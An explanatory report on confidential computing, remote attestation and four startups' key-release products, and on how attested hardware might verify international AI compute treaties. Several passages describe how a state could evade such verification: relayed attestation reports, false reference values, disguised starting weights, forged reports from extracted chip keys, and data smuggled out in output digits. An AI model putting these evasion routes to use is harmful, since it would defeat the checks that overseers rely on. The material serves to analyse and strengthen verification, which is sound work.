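# Confidential-computing startups as suppliers of AI compute verification

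## What confidential computing is and what the four firms sell

Confidential computing protects data while a computer is processing it. The computation runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE, also called an enclave), a part of a processor's memory and execution that the chip isolates from the machine's operator and operating system. The chip can also give a remote party signed evidence of which software it loaded there. Banks, health services and governments use the technique to run sensitive work on machines they do not control. Some proposals for verifying international agreements on AI would use it to show one state what another state's AI chips have been doing.

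Fortanix, Anjuna, Edgeless Systems and Opaque Systems are startups that sell confidential-computing software. None of them makes chips or is known to have a contract for treaty verification. Opaque may soon stop selling anything, because Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, agreed in October 2026 to buy it.

### A hospital and a server it does not trust

Take a hospital that wants an AI model to read patient records and rents a cloud server for the job. It encrypts the records on disk and encrypts them again on the way to the cloud. Neither measure helps at the moment of use. A program can only work on data in the computer's memory, and as Insight Partners' *Inside Anjuna's confidential computing approach to data protection* (2026) explains, the data typically sit there decrypted, readable by anyone who can get into the machine. That includes the cloud's administrators. It also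 includes an intruder who has taken over the hypervisor, the program that divides one physical machine among many tenants. Engineers call data in this exposed state "data in use". The gap is no secret in the industry: Fortanix (2026) reports a survey in which 93% of AI leaders understood that ordinary encryption does not cover data during AI processing, while only half could fully verify that protection was in place when a model was running. (Fortanix sells the remedy, so the second number deserves some caution.)

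A TEE closes the gap in memory. According to RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation*, an encryption engine encrypts data before they go out to memory and decrypts them only when the computation needs them, so an administrator who copies the server's memory gets ciphertext. Researchers have broken such enclaves on hardware in their own possession. This contradicts a claim RAND cites from a vendor, the digital-asset custodian Vaultody, that the enclaves are tamper-proof against physical access.

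The hospital still has a problem, and Bursell (2025), in *Security for AI with Confidential Computing*, puts it neatly. He directs the Confidential Computing Consortium, an industry body within the Linux Foundation. If the hospital distrusts the operator, it has no reason to believe the operator's assurance that the work is running inside a TEE. Remote attestation replaces the assurance with a signature from the chip. In a typical exchange:

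1. The server loads the software into the TEE and the chip takes a measurement of it. This is a cryptographic hash, a short string that comes out differently if even one bit of the software differs. The full process, Bursell notes, also checks the chip's microcode and firmware.
2. The chip writes the measurement into a report. The report also contains a random number that the hospital has just sent, so that nobody can replay an old report, and a fingerprint of a public key generated inside the TEE. The chip signs all of it with a key of its own.
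3. The hospital, or an attestation service that it trusts, checks that the signature traces back to Intel, AMD, NVIDIA or whoever made the chip. It then compares the measurement with a reference value, the known-good hash of the software it expects.
4. If both checks succeed, the hospital encrypts the records so that only this TEE can open them, or releases a decryption key to it.

The hospital now knows that a particular program started on a genuine chip, but not whether the program is trustworthy. A model server that copies every patient record into a public log will pass attestation if its hash matches the reference value. Somebody has to read the code before accepting its hash as the reference value.

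A second limit is that the measurement normally describes the software at loading time. The hash does not cover model weights and records that arrive afterwards unless the program hashes them too and adds the result to what the chip signs. In a conference talk, Bursell sketched how this could work across the life of a model. A developer trains inside a TEE, obtains a signed hash covering the datasets and the training model, and embeds that certificate in the finished inference engine (the software that answers users' questions). The engine also runs in a TEE and gets its own certificate, so that a user could trace an answer back to the data behind it. The design uses one TEE at each stage, and he reported no trial of it on a large model.

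Everything above depends on the root of trust, the key and circuitry that the maker builds into the chip. Anyone who extracted a valid signing key could produce false reports that pass the same checks as genuine ones, and even carefully written software at the hospital would not detect them.

Compliance departments use "attestation" to mean documents that people write and sign. RAND's page also covers this sense, which includes documents that record a model's approved use or give assurances about its performance, fairness and robustness. A chip's report instead contains hashes and version numbers, which don't show whether a model is fair or dangerous.

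### Enclaves, virtual machines and GPUs

The hospital could buy this protection in several forms, which differ mostly in how much software goes inside the boundary.

Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) protect part of a single running program, called an enclave, and treat the operating system outside it as hostile. The main advantage is that the protected code can be small enough for a person to read through. Enclaves are harder to develop for, however, because the code inside them cannot use the operating system's services in the usual way. Insight Partners recall that using the hardware once meant rewriting applications from scratch. Much of the startups' early business was sparing customers that work.

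A confidential virtual machine protects a whole virtual computer, including its operating system. AMD's version is SEV-SNP and Intel's is Trust Domain Extensions (TDX). The chip encrypts the virtual machine's memory and keeps the hypervisor out, and an existing application can usually run inside without changes. But the hospital now relies on an entire operating system, which is far more code than anyone is likely to review. Measurement is also more complicated, because the chip often hashes only the virtual machine's firmware at launch. The firmware then has to measure the operating system's kernel, and the kernel has to check the disk, before the hospital can verify anything about the AI software.

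Large models need graphics processors (GPUs), and NVIDIA offers a confidential mode on recent generations, including Hopper and Blackwell. The driver and the program that sends work to the GPU run on an ordinary processor, so the usual arrangement pairs a confidential GPU with a confidential virtual machine and encrypts the traffic between them. The hospital then needs evidence about two chips, often from two manufacturers, and evidence that the two are communicating with each other. Fortanix's *Armet AI* page calls the combined check "composite attestation". Fortanix's software handles it together with NRAS, a remote attestation service that NVIDIA runs for its GPUs.

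In February 2025, a listener asked Bursell about models that need many accelerators at once. He answered that standards for extending trust across chips were still in progress, though maturing. This limitation matters to a company training a frontier model, but not to the hospital with one server.

### Who supplies what

The chipmakers supply the isolation and the root of trust. Cloud companies and server makers supply the machines, the buildings and the network. The startups supply software that packages a workload for a TEE, starts it there, collects the chip's reports, applies the customer's policy on which measurements are acceptable, and manages the keys.

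In two of Fortanix's partnerships, other companies supply the infrastructure and Fortanix supplies the security software. Evertiq's *L&T Vyoma, Fortanix partner to deliver confidential computing* (2026) reports that in India, Larsen & Toubro provides data centers, computing power and networking through its cloud business L&T Vyoma, while Fortanix secures the data and AI workloads using NVIDIA's confidential computing. A similar arrangement, which Fortanix announced in December 2025, combines ProLiant servers from Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) and Blackwell GPUs from NVIDIA with Fortanix's Armet AI software. Both accounts rest on company announcements, so they are better evidence of each company's intended role than of how many such machines are running.

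These roles can overlap. NVIDIA makes the GPU and also runs a service that checks the GPU's reports. Amazon combines even more of the roles. RAND lists its Nitro Enclaves alongside Intel's and AMD's products, but Amazon's own hypervisor and hardware provide the isolation, and Amazon signs the attestation. That may be enough for a hospital worried about outside intruders or its own staff, but a hospital worried about Amazon itself would have only Amazon's word to rely on.

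The startups' software also changes whom customers have to trust. Edgeless Systems advertises that it removes cloud administrators from the "trusted computing base", the set of components that must behave correctly for the protection to hold. This is a real gain, but the software that checks reports and hands out keys also belongs to that set. Unless customers can inspect what the supplier ships, they replace trust in the cloud's staff with trust in a much smaller company.

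### The four firms

**Fortanix** was founded in 2016 and has offices in Santa Clara, California, the Netherlands, India and Singapore. Its AI products are Armet AI, a ready-made platform for building and running AI agents, and Fortanix Confidential AI, which runs AI workloads in TEEs on both CPUs and GPUs. On 19 October 2026, Fortanix Confidential AI added support for Confidential Containers, an open-source project that runs containers (applications packaged with everything they need to run) in TEEs under Kubernetes, the common software for managing containers across many machines. Fortanix Confidential Computing Manager handles attestation for both products, and Fortanix Data Security Manager holds the keys.

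**Anjuna**, based in Palo Alto, California, took part in the startup accelerator Y Combinator's winter 2018 class. Ayal Yogev, its chief executive, founded it with Yan Michalevsky, who had done doctoral research in security and applied cryptography at Stanford. Its main product, Seaglass, runs existing applications inside enclaves without changes to their code. A second product, Northstar, lets several organizations work together on sensitive data and AI workloads in an isolated environment. Northstar grew out of Seaglass AI Clean Rooms, which Anjuna previewed in 2024. In April 2026 Insight Partners, an investor in Anjuna, described a planned additional layer to control what AI agents may do.

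**Edgeless Systems** was founded in Bochum, Germany, in 2020. Its Contrast software manages confidential containers on Kubernetes, and an older tool, MarbleRun, does a similar job for SGX enclaves. Its Privatemode AI is a finished AI service whose customers send encrypted prompts and never handle the enclaves themselves. The company says its technology protects 50 million patient records in Germany's national health record system.

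**Opaque Systems** grew out of research at the University of California, Berkeley, and is based in San Francisco. The project began about ten years ago, and the company dates from 2021 (SiliconANGLE, *Opaque raises $24M at $300M valuation for 'confidential AI' platform*, 2026). Opaque (2025) introduced the two main parts of its platform together: Opaque Studio, where developers assemble AI agents, and the Confidential Runtime, which runs them on attested hardware. The runtime checks the configuration before a job, enforces policy while it runs and produces hardware-signed audit logs afterwards. In May 2026 the company bought technology for confidential training from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi (Opaque, 2026). The technology included fully homomorphic encryption, a method of computing on data without decrypting them. In June the company announced version 3.0 of the platform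 and Agent Manifest, an open standard for verifiable AI agents (Opaque, 2026).

Infosecurity Magazine's *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup* (2026) dates the announcement of Anthropic's acquisition of Opaque to 13 October and says that Opaque's team will join Anthropic to strengthen security controls across its models. The parties did not publish the price, according to StartupCafe's *Un startup co-fondat de românca Raluca Ada Popa și de Ion Stoica*. LeMagIT's *IA et informatique confidentielle* (2026) expects Anthropic to absorb the technology as well as the team. By 19 October, Kovacs (2026) was describing the acquisition as done in *Anthropic Acquires Confidential AI Startup Opaque Systems*. It is much less clear what will happen to the platform's existing customers. In *Anthropic、機密AI企業Opaque Systemsの技術・人材を獲得*, written for a small Japanese security site, 三村 (2026) reports that Opaque is moving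 to wind up its business. That would fit a purchase made for the team, but it is a single report. For now, Opaque's platform is best treated as a product that was available until October 2026, though the open-source work may last longer.

### Attestation and compute agreements

Suppose two states agree that neither will train an AI model with more than a certain amount of computation. The Verifier (the state or body checking compliance) needs good grounds to believe that the Prover (the state showing that it complies) has kept to the limit, while the Prover keeps its model weights, code and data secret. Inspectors can count the chips in a building but can't easily see what the chips are computing, and a machine training a forbidden model may look just like one answering customers' questions. Attestation might help because it ties a particular program to a particular chip without exposing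 the data inside. Dumitrescu's *Romanian co-founded tech company Opaque acquired by Anthropic* quotes Opaque's statement on the sale, which describes a similar aim of giving organizations "cryptographic evidence of what ran, where it ran, and under which policies" for their AI agents. But a Verifier is in a harder position than a customer such as a hospital, which picks the software and rents the server from a company that wants to keep its business. The Prover writes the software, owns the building, and could have a state laboratory attack the chips. It could also run the forbidden training on other chips and never request an attestation report from them.

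## What verifying a compute agreement would ask of attested computing

In July 2025, Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, proposed a scheme for a Verifier in this position. They deliberately made the problem hard by assuming that a state can split a training run among many small data centers at little cost, that better algorithms may quickly raise what a given amount of compute can achieve, and that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work that a treaty may have to cover. On those assumptions, they judged that nobody could verify rules on data-center computing today, but that five years of serious effort would make it possible.

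Harack and colleagues call their goal verifiable confidential computing. It would let a Prover keep its computations secret from everyone else, yet show exactly and completely what it did, at a time and place it chooses. Completeness is the hard part, because a Verifier cares what all of the Prover's machines are doing. Attestation told the hospital that one program had started on one machine, and the hospital had no reason to care about the cloud company's other machines. Harack and colleagues know of no system that meets the goal, but they offer a way to come close.

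### From the Prover's data center to a result

The scheme relies on cryptographic commitments, which are short strings, usually hashes, that fix a piece of data without revealing it. If the Prover hashes its training code today and gives the Verifier the hash, the Verifier cannot read the code. If the Prover presents the code next year, the Verifier can hash it and check that the two strings match, so the Prover cannot substitute more innocuous code without being detected. A Prover can also commit to a very large number of items and reveal only the few that the Verifier picks, so the Verifier can check a large record by seeing a small part of it.

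Applied to a cap on training compute, the scheme would run like this:

1. The two states inspect two facilities. One is the Prover's own data center. The other is a neutral data center, which the parties jointly build, inspect and secure, preferably in a third country. Around each they set up a digital perimeter, a boundary that no data should be able to cross without the Verifier noticing.
2. The Prover trains its model at home. As the work proceeds, the machines generate commitments to the code, the data and the parameters, and the Verifier receives them.
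3. The Prover sends the real code, data and records to the neutral data center in encrypted form. Machines there decrypt them inside TEEs, hash them and compare the hashes with the commitments.
4. If the hashes match, the machines run the Verifier's checks on the real data. The Prover can read the checking program beforehand, but the Verifier may keep its test material secret.
5. Both states learn the result. Nothing else leaves, and the machines delete the Prover's data.

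The records in step 3 would include a training plan (the dataset, algorithm, settings and starting weights) and a transcript of how the weights changed during training. A checking program could use these to work out how much compute the run needed. It would still have to establish that the training recorded in the transcript produced the model. Repeating the whole run would establish this, but would take as much compute as the original training. Checkers could instead repeat selected stretches and compare the weights, allowing for small differences caused by hardware noise.

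Harack and colleagues also describe an optional lock on the finished model. The Prover's machines encrypt the model with two keys, one from each state, and the Prover cannot use it until the Verifier hands over its key after the checks. The startups sell a similar feature, key release, in which a workload receives a decryption key only after passing attestation. In the treaty version, the Prover would be locking up its own property, and an unresolved dispute could leave it without a model that had been very expensive to train.

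### Who makes the commitments

None of this works if the commitments in step 2 are false. Harack and colleagues give two ways of making them credible.

One variant uses the confidential computing features that leading AI chips already have, so states could cover an important part of AI compute fairly quickly. The hardware attests to the code it has loaded, and the system then commits to the inputs, the outputs and any code that the Prover keeps hidden. These commitments would be only as reliable as the chips' signing keys and the software around them, and Harack and colleagues do not promise that either would withstand a state with capable hackers.

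The network variant leaves the AI chips unchanged and puts new hardware between them. As data pass through, a device stores a full copy for the Prover and sends the Verifier a stream of commitments. This could cover older chips that have no confidential mode, and the devices could be simple enough for both states to inspect. But they have yet to be designed and built, and nobody yet knows what they would cost or how much they would slow the network. Chips in a pod, a group of dozens to hundreds that work as a unit, may exchange far too much data to log, so the practical place for a device is the pod's gateway, where it can record what enters and leaves but not what happens inside. If the two states cannot agree on a device that both trust, each could install its own, and perhaps a third party could add another. All the devices would commit to the same traffic, and a mismatch would raise an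 alarm.

States could run both variants at once, so that a Prover would have to defeat two separate roots of trust. They could also do without confidential computing on the Prover's side, since Harack and colleagues say in a footnote that it is strictly necessary only in the neutral data center. Two states could therefore agree on a compute treaty, verify it with network devices and never put confidential-computing software in a training cluster. For the startups, the only demand common to every design comes from one specialized facility, or a few.

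### Inspectors, cameras and chips that nobody can check

In either variant, both states must inspect all the hardware involved and then monitor it continuously. Inspectors would check the building against its plans, and the machines and cables against the declared layout. Video cameras, infrared and acoustic sensors, radar and accelerometers could then monitor for tampering without recording what the chips compute. Inspectors would return at random and whenever the Prover wanted to change equipment or the Verifier raised a challenge. Machines could also answer a cryptographic query every few seconds, which would make it hard to remove and modify one unnoticed. A missed response would be weak evidence of tampering by itself, because AI chips often break down.

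In the commercial case, the hospital relied on the chip's report so that it would not have to visit the server, but a Verifier would need both the report and the visit. The supplier's software would become one component in a system that also includes fences, cameras and people.

Inspectors cannot fully check the inside of a leading AI chip. It has tens of billions of transistors in dozens of layers, and Harack and colleagues know of no way to image them all without destroying the chip. Destroying a sample would not verify the rest, because nobody can prove that the surviving chips are identical to it. The states could watch the chips being made, but companies such as TSMC and NVIDIA would resist letting a rival power see their trade secrets. Older, simpler chips are easier to check but slower. For now, a Chinese Verifier in an American data center would have to take NVIDIA's root of trust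 largely on faith, and an American Verifier would have the same difficulty with Huawei's.

Some problems would remain even with perfect chips. A Prover might smuggle data across the perimeter in the least significant digits of ordinary outputs. An AI system that uses the internet while it works could carry data in and out in ways that Harack and colleagues think may be impossible to police. The neutral data center would also need to withstand the best-equipped intelligence services in the world. Harack and colleagues say that construction could plausibly begin at once, but that the security problems have no publicly known robust solution. They call the facility's feasibility "a major crux" for AI verification.

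### One layer out of six

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), published in the same month, starts instead from what a Verifier has to establish, then looks for independent ways of establishing it. It deals with large-scale computing, meaning thousands of AI chips running for several months. The Verifier has to confirm that the Prover produced its declared models and outputs in the way it says, and that those models, data and code have the required properties. It also has to account for all the computing in known data centers and rule out hidden data centers.

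They describe six layers of verification:

- security features on the AI chips themselves
- network taps, which intercept data passing between chips
- analog sensors, such as power meters, whose readings should add up to the declared workload
- whistleblower programs
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work

Each layer, if fully built, could in their view verify compliance alone, and several together would cover one another's weak points. The three that depend on people need the least preparation. The technical ones, they expect, will remain open to circumvention until a good deal of research is done. (The work is a RAND working paper that draws on 18 expert interviews and had not gone through formal peer review.)

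Confidential computing belongs to the on-chip layer, where Baker and colleagues call it helpful but "not required". They do require secure boot, which lets a chip start only with approved firmware and operating software. A TEE can attest to a job that somebody chose to run inside it, but a Prover might never ask for an attestation report. Secure boot, if nobody can switch it off unnoticed, could force the chip to run system software that signs a certificate for every job, so that a Prover could neither skip a certificate nor delete it afterwards. Confidential computing lets the Verifier test the Prover's models and data without seeing them, which is valuable, but other arrangements could protect those secrets.

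This division of labor is awkward for the startups because the chipmaker builds secure boot and normally decides which system software to approve. Baker and colleagues think it may be possible to transfer that approval to a Verifier, but only if the chipmaker had designed the chip to allow it. A startup can collect reports and apply a policy to them, but it cannot by itself make a chip report everything.

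Baker and colleagues also have little confidence in the chips. Makers often trade security for speed, the Verifier may distrust the company that designed or manufactured the hardware, and a flaw in the silicon usually cannot be repaired after manufacture. In the worst case, states would have to replace millions of expensive chips. Baker and colleagues do not rule out that existing features are good enough, but their doubts are a large part of the case for taps and sensors, which engineers could design for security alone and add to existing machines.

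A more recent paper, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, April 2026), rates 20 mechanisms for monitoring, verification and enforcement as currently deployable, near-term, "requires R&D" or speculative. It rates workload attestation with TEEs as "requires R&D" for governance-grade use on AI chips, which on this scale means that the idea is technically plausible but has no working prototype. The paper rates a related mechanism, remote attestation through cryptographic licensing, as near-term if it builds on commercial TEEs and as "requires R&D" if it must resist a state with physical access to the chips.

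The split rating is the more informative of the two, because it shows how much depends on the adversary. Baker and colleagues report that developers have already released a limited open-source version of workload certificates, so "no working prototype" sounds too strong when taken alone. But Ansari's standard is whether a system would withstand a hostile state, and no one has shown that this one would. The ratings are one author's reading of published work, and Ansari took the more cautious view where sources disagreed. Ansari also finds TEE attestation well suited to domestic regulation and company self-regulation, but leaves it out of the core mechanisms for a multilateral treaty, which include physical inspection and cryptographic proof of training.

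### Five requirements for a supplier

Together, these three works imply five requirements for a supplier. First, the supplier must identify the workload correctly. A program with an unchanged hash can train for a day or for half a year, depending on settings it reads after it starts, so the supplier's software must also tie the settings, the dataset and the starting weights to the attestation report.

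A Prover could evade a compute cap by hiding where a run's starting weights came from. Suppose a treaty caps each model at 100 units of compute. The Prover trains a model for 60 units and saves it, then declares a new run that secretly starts from the saved weights and uses another 60. Each run looks compliant, but the final model has had 120 units of training. Harack and colleagues mention a rule that would help, which is that the starting weights of any supposedly new model must match a source of randomness the Verifier can check. A dishonest Prover could also disguise a model's weights as ordinary data. Baker and colleagues list identifying such obfuscated workloads as an open research problem.

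Attested computing would also have to cover every relevant machine. If a tenth of a cluster's chips sit outside the system, they can do in ten months roughly what the whole cluster does in one. A supplier could help by keeping an inventory of chips, matching each chip to its reports and flagging gaps. It could not find a data center that the Prover never declared, which takes satellite images, records of electricity use and intelligence work. Harack and colleagues ask how worried a Verifier should be if a perfect system covers 80% of the Prover's hardware, and conclude that it depends on the politics of the agreement. A supplier should at least be able to identify the hardware its system covers.

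The system also has to resist a state that owns the hardware. Ansari separates three kinds of attacker. Companies trying to dodge a rule will mostly attack firmware and software. Well-funded groups outside government can also measure a chip's power use or disturb its voltage. States have laboratories that can open a chip and alter its circuits. Ansari proposes that an attack should leave evidence for inspectors to find, rather than that chips be impossible to break into, much as the International Atomic Energy Agency looks for signs of diverted nuclear material. Ansari adds that not even a state could plausibly edit thousands of chips one at a time, and that a backdoor inserted during design or manufacture is the more serious danger. The difficulty of editing many chips protects attestation less than it protects some other mechanisms, since the signing key of even one opened chip may be enough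 to forge reports.

Both rival states would need to read the software's source code, build the program themselves and get the same hash that the chips report. If only the supplier can do this, each state has to trust a private company, quite possibly one based in the other state. Harack and colleagues propose developing the verification software either jointly, as American and Soviet teams did with nuclear verification equipment, or in the open, with large rewards for anyone who finds a flaw. The test questions can stay secret, since a Prover who knew them could prepare its model to pass. A commercial supplier will usually want to ship a security fix within days, but every fix changes the measurement, and both states would have to review the new version before accepting its hash as the reference value.

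All of this has to work on a cluster of thousands of chips for months. Some chips will fail in that time, and their replacements, possibly installed with an inspector watching, must attest and join the job without leaving a gap in the record. The protection must also cover the connections between chips, which Ansari believes current GPU implementations cannot do. And it must not slow training so much that the Prover refuses to use it.

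### Three jobs with different enemies

How much each requirement matters depends on the supplier's job. The most ambitious job would be to instrument the Prover's data center with software that collects attestation reports and generates the commitments. All five requirements apply fully there, because the supplier's customer is also its most likely attacker. The Prover installs the software, employs the technicians and has months of access to the machines, with no oversight beyond what the cameras and inspectors can see. It already knows its own secrets, so it would attack to falsify the record, either by getting a signed report for a run that never happened or by leaving out the report for one that did.

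Equipping the neutral data center is a smaller job because there are fewer machines to cover, and it is the one job for which Harack and colleagues consider confidential computing indispensable. Neither state can approach the hardware without the other's agreement, so a long physical attack is much harder. But a single server may hold both the Prover's most valuable model and the Verifier's secret tests, which makes it an excellent target. Each state would fear theft by the other, and both would have to worry about the host country and the supplier. Harack and colleagues suggest that each state might reserve the right to wipe or even destroy every device in the building that stores data.

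Inspectable software matters most here because the checking program could be used for theft, for instance by encoding pieces of the model in its answers. Baker and colleagues would limit this by letting the program return very little, perhaps just "pass" or "fail". Harack and colleagues also consider cutting the building off from outside networks. A product that sends each GPU report to NVIDIA's online attestation service would then need a version that checks reports locally, and a state that distrusts NVIDIA might insist on local checking anyway.

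The remaining job is to support bilateral model tests, in which one party brings a model, the other brings secret tests, and a TEE keeps each from copying the other's material. The UK AI Security Institute has already piloted this with Anthropic and OpenMined, a nonprofit that builds privacy software. Such a test doesn't need to establish what other machines are doing, so coverage isn't required, and a modest number of chips may be enough. Each party worries about theft by the other, and the tester also has to know that the model in the TEE is the one the developer actually deploys, because a developer could submit a tamer copy. The risk of an attack on the hardware depends heavily on who hosts the machine. If the parties are companies, a contract and concern for its reputation discourage the host from attacking its own server. These would do little to deter a rival state, which could attack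 the chips just as a Prover could in its own data center. Still, either side can withhold its most sensitive material, and a compromised test would not by itself hide a forbidden training run. This job is also the closest to what existing products do, such as Anjuna's Northstar.

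## How the firms' products check a workload before releasing keys

Companies mostly use attestation to decide who gets a decryption key. Suppose an AI developer licenses a model to a hospital, which wants to run it on its own servers because patient records must stay in the building. The hospital's administrators could then copy the weights and stop paying. This case resembles a treaty more closely than renting a cloud server does, because the owner of the hardware is also the one who might cheat.

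### From encrypted weights to a running model

NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* sets out the steps for Confidential Containers, the open-source project that Fortanix now supports. Slightly simplified, they are:

1. The developer builds and signs the software that will run the model, encrypts the weights, and writes a policy stating which software and hardware may receive the key.
2. The confidential-computing supplier and the operator of the servers register the reference values. These cover the guest operating system, the application, its permitted settings and the state of the GPU.
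3. Kubernetes picks a suitable server and starts the application inside a confidential virtual machine. The processor measures what it loads.
4. The application needs its weights, so software inside the virtual machine asks a key broker, the service that controls the key, to release it. The software also obtains a nonce, the one-time random number that prevents replays.
5. The same software collects signed evidence from the processor and the GPU, with the nonce included, and sends it to the broker.
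6. The broker and an attestation service check the signatures, compare the measurements with the reference values, and reject unexpected firmware or revoked certificates.
7. If everything matches, the broker sends the key into the virtual machine over an encrypted channel. The application decrypts the weights in protected memory and starts answering requests.

A report from the wrong program will pass if somebody has registered the wrong reference value. In NVIDIA's sequence, the server's operator helps register those values, which is reasonable when everyone wants the deployment to work. But a Prover in the same position could cheat by registering the hash of the wrong program. Fortanix's *AI Attestation* warns that a valid report checked against incorrect reference values "creates false assurance".

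What the measurement covers depends on the product. According to Edgeless Systems' *Attestation in Contrast*, the processor measures the operating system's kernel, the small file system it starts from, and the command line that configures it. The command line contains a hash of the main file system, so a single measurement covers all of Contrast's own software inside the virtual machine. The measurement does not cover the customer's application, which is specified in a separate document. This document lists the containers that may run, each by its hash, along with the environment variables, storage mounts and calls from the host that the virtual machine will accept. The chip signs a hash of the document in another field of the attestation report. When the virtual machine starts, a small program hashes the document it finds and stops the launch if the result differs from the signed hash.

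Confidential AI, a company that runs its own version of Kubernetes, measures each server node as a whole, before the containers start. Two applications running different code on the same node therefore produce the same attestation, as the company explains in *Attestation-gated Key Release for Confidential Computing Workloads*. It had to build a separate identity for each workload so that its key broker could distinguish them. When a supplier calls a workload "attested", it may therefore mean that the exact program was measured, or only the system image underneath it.

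### Combining evidence from two chips

During inference, the model's weights, prompts and outputs are all in the GPU's memory, which the CPU's attestation report does not cover, so the GPU signs its own report. According to Fortanix, this report contains the GPU's identity, firmware version, driver state and memory-isolation settings. NVIDIA's attestation service, NRAS, or an on-premises verifier compares these with values that NVIDIA publishes. None of them identifies the customer's application, so evidence about the application has to come from the CPU.

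The two reports then have to be linked. In the version of NVIDIA's *Attestation and Key-Release Flow* for whole virtual machines, software inside the virtual machine ties the processor's evidence, the GPU's evidence and the guest measurements to one nonce. The nonce shows that all the evidence is fresh, but it does not by itself show that the two chips are in the same machine, since anyone can forward a nonce. The developer has to trust the measured software to take the report from the GPU it will actually use.

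Tinfoil, which sells confidential AI inference, checks the GPUs when the machine boots. According to its *Attestation architecture*, the boot code examines each GPU with NVIDIA's own tool and aborts if one fails. The processor has already measured that boot code, so a customer who checks the processor's report also indirectly checks the GPUs, provided the boot code is correct.

Fortanix has published two descriptions of its composite attestation, and they don't quite agree. In *AI Attestation*, the processor's measurement includes a cryptographic reference to the GPU's state, so the chip itself signs the link. Gururaj (2025), in *Securing Enterprise Applications and AI Pipelines with Attestation Gated Secure Key Release*, instead describes Fortanix Confidential Computing Manager receiving both reports, validating them and issuing a certificate that binds them together. If Gururaj's account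 is the accurate one, Fortanix's software vouches for the pairing. A hospital may not care about the difference, but two rival states would want to know whose signature they were relying on. (Intel (2026) offers a combined check of processor and NVIDIA GPU through its own Trust Authority service.)

### Why the report must be tied to the connection

A broker can receive two genuine, fresh reports and still send the key to the wrong place. Suppose an administrator at the hospital runs a modified application on an unprotected server and keeps the approved application running properly on another. The modified application asks for the key. When the nonce arrives, the administrator forwards it to the approved application, collects a valid report, and presents that report as the unprotected server's own. If the broker then sends the key over the same connection, the administrator can read it.

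TLS, the protocol that secures web traffic, does not prevent this relay attack. *Session Attestation for Unmodified TLS Services in Confidential Virtual Machines* (2026) explains that a valid TLS identity and valid attestation evidence are not enough if they authenticate different endpoints. It also cites earlier work on designs that combine the two, in which an attacker who stole a reusable credential could relay or substitute evidence.

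The usual remedy is for the approved software to put a fingerprint of the TEE's own public key in a report field that software can fill. The broker encrypts the model's key to that public key, so the administrator can still relay the report but can't read the reply. Contrast's reports include such a fingerprint. Fortanix embeds the attestation evidence in a certificate request, and the workload then uses the certificate to authenticate itself when it asks for its key.

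Binding a report to a channel can require changing the application or its TLS software. *Session Attestation* proposes TLSLatch, a system that avoids those changes, and tests it in a confidential virtual machine on a processor from the Chinese chipmaker Hygon. The technique is therefore not limited to American hardware, although the four firms' documentation mostly covers chips from Intel, AMD and NVIDIA.

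A Prover could also keep one server running the approved training program and use a relay to forward the Verifier's queries to it while the real training went on elsewhere. Binding the report to the channel would show which TEE was answering, but not where it was located.

### Who does what in the four products

The products divide the checking and the key release differently:

| | Fortanix | Edgeless Contrast | Anjuna Seaglass | Opaque's Weight Custody Manifest |
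|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks the evidence | Confidential Computing Manager | Coordinator | Policy Manager | Key broker |
| Holds the conditions | Policy in Confidential Computing Manager | Manifest | Policies in the Policy Manager | Manifest signed by model builder and custodian |
| Gives the workload | Keys and other secrets from Data Security Manager | A certificate and workload secrets | Secrets from HashiCorp Vault | The model's decryption key |

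**Fortanix** checks the workload in one product and keeps the key in another. Confidential Computing Manager verifies the processor's report through a service from AMD, Intel or Microsoft, takes the GPU result from NRAS, and applies conditions on the region, workload and tenant. It then returns a short-lived certificate. The workload presents the certificate to Data Security Manager, which releases the key into the TEE's memory. The system logs each attestation, certificate and release. Gururaj, who works for Fortanix, claims that this record is immutable and ready for regulators.

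As Gururaj describes it, Data Security Manager checks that a trusted authority within Confidential Computing Manager issued the certificate. He does not say whether it also re-examines the chips' evidence. If it does not, someone who could make Confidential Computing Manager issue a false certificate would get the key without attacking any hardware.

Fortanix announced support for Confidential Containers on 19 October 2026, connecting both products to the project's open-source workflow. Red Hat's *Introducing Confidential Containers Trustee* describes the project's existing checking service, Trustee, which includes a key broker, an attestation service and a provider of reference values. Fortanix's plugins add Confidential Computing Manager for attestation and Data Security Manager for key release. In the announcement, Fortanix describes the product as available now but says that it "is developing"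 the plugins, so it is unclear how much of the open-source code was ready that day. Fortanix also offers a fully air-gapped version, with no connection to outside networks, which a neutral data center might well require.

NVIDIA leaves such a product to others. Its *Attestation* covers the concepts and a local test, and refers readers to the Confidential Containers project for production deployment. Another company may still have to keep the servers matching the reference values. Spectro Cloud, which manages Kubernetes clusters, does this alongside Fortanix. A joint article by the two firms lists firmware updates, kernel upgrades and changes to a workload's resource limits among the events that make this difficult.

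**Edgeless Systems** runs its verifier, the Coordinator, in a separate confidential virtual machine. The customer gives the Coordinator a manifest, a file that lists the acceptable measurements and the hashes of the permitted policy documents. Edgeless Systems' *Set manifest* specifies that workloads do not start until the Coordinator has a valid manifest. A workload that passes the Coordinator's check receives a certificate that lets it join the other approved workloads.

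The customer must also verify the Coordinator, using a command-line tool that has the Coordinator's reference values built in. Edgeless Systems says this tool is effectively the root of trust for the deployment. The chip's key still matters, but a doctored copy of the tool could approve a doctored Coordinator. To guard against this, two states could each compile the tool from source code they had reviewed. According to Edgeless Systems' *Configure GPU support*, Contrast supports confidential GPU work only on physical servers with AMD's SEV-SNP, so customers with Intel TDX servers cannot yet use it for this purpose.

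**Anjuna** relies on HashiCorp Vault, a widely used program for storing passwords and keys. Anjuna's Policy Manager is a plugin that lets Vault accept an attestation report as proof of identity. Anjuna's *Introduction* describes how the Anjuna Runtime starts with the application inside the TEE, sends the report to the Policy Manager, fetches the secrets and makes them available to the application. Developers therefore don't have to write any attestation code. Anjuna also claims that attackers cannot reuse or forge the reports, which is true only while the chip's signing key remains secret.

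Customers install Anjuna's software themselves, and Anjuna's *Architecture* says that it needs no telemetry and no service run by Anjuna. On Microsoft's Azure cloud, however, the Policy Manager can retrieve its own secrets only after Microsoft's attestation service verifies it. A customer who distrusts Microsoft would be better off with the version for physical servers with AMD SEV-SNP, which Anjuna has supported since Policy Manager 3.1.

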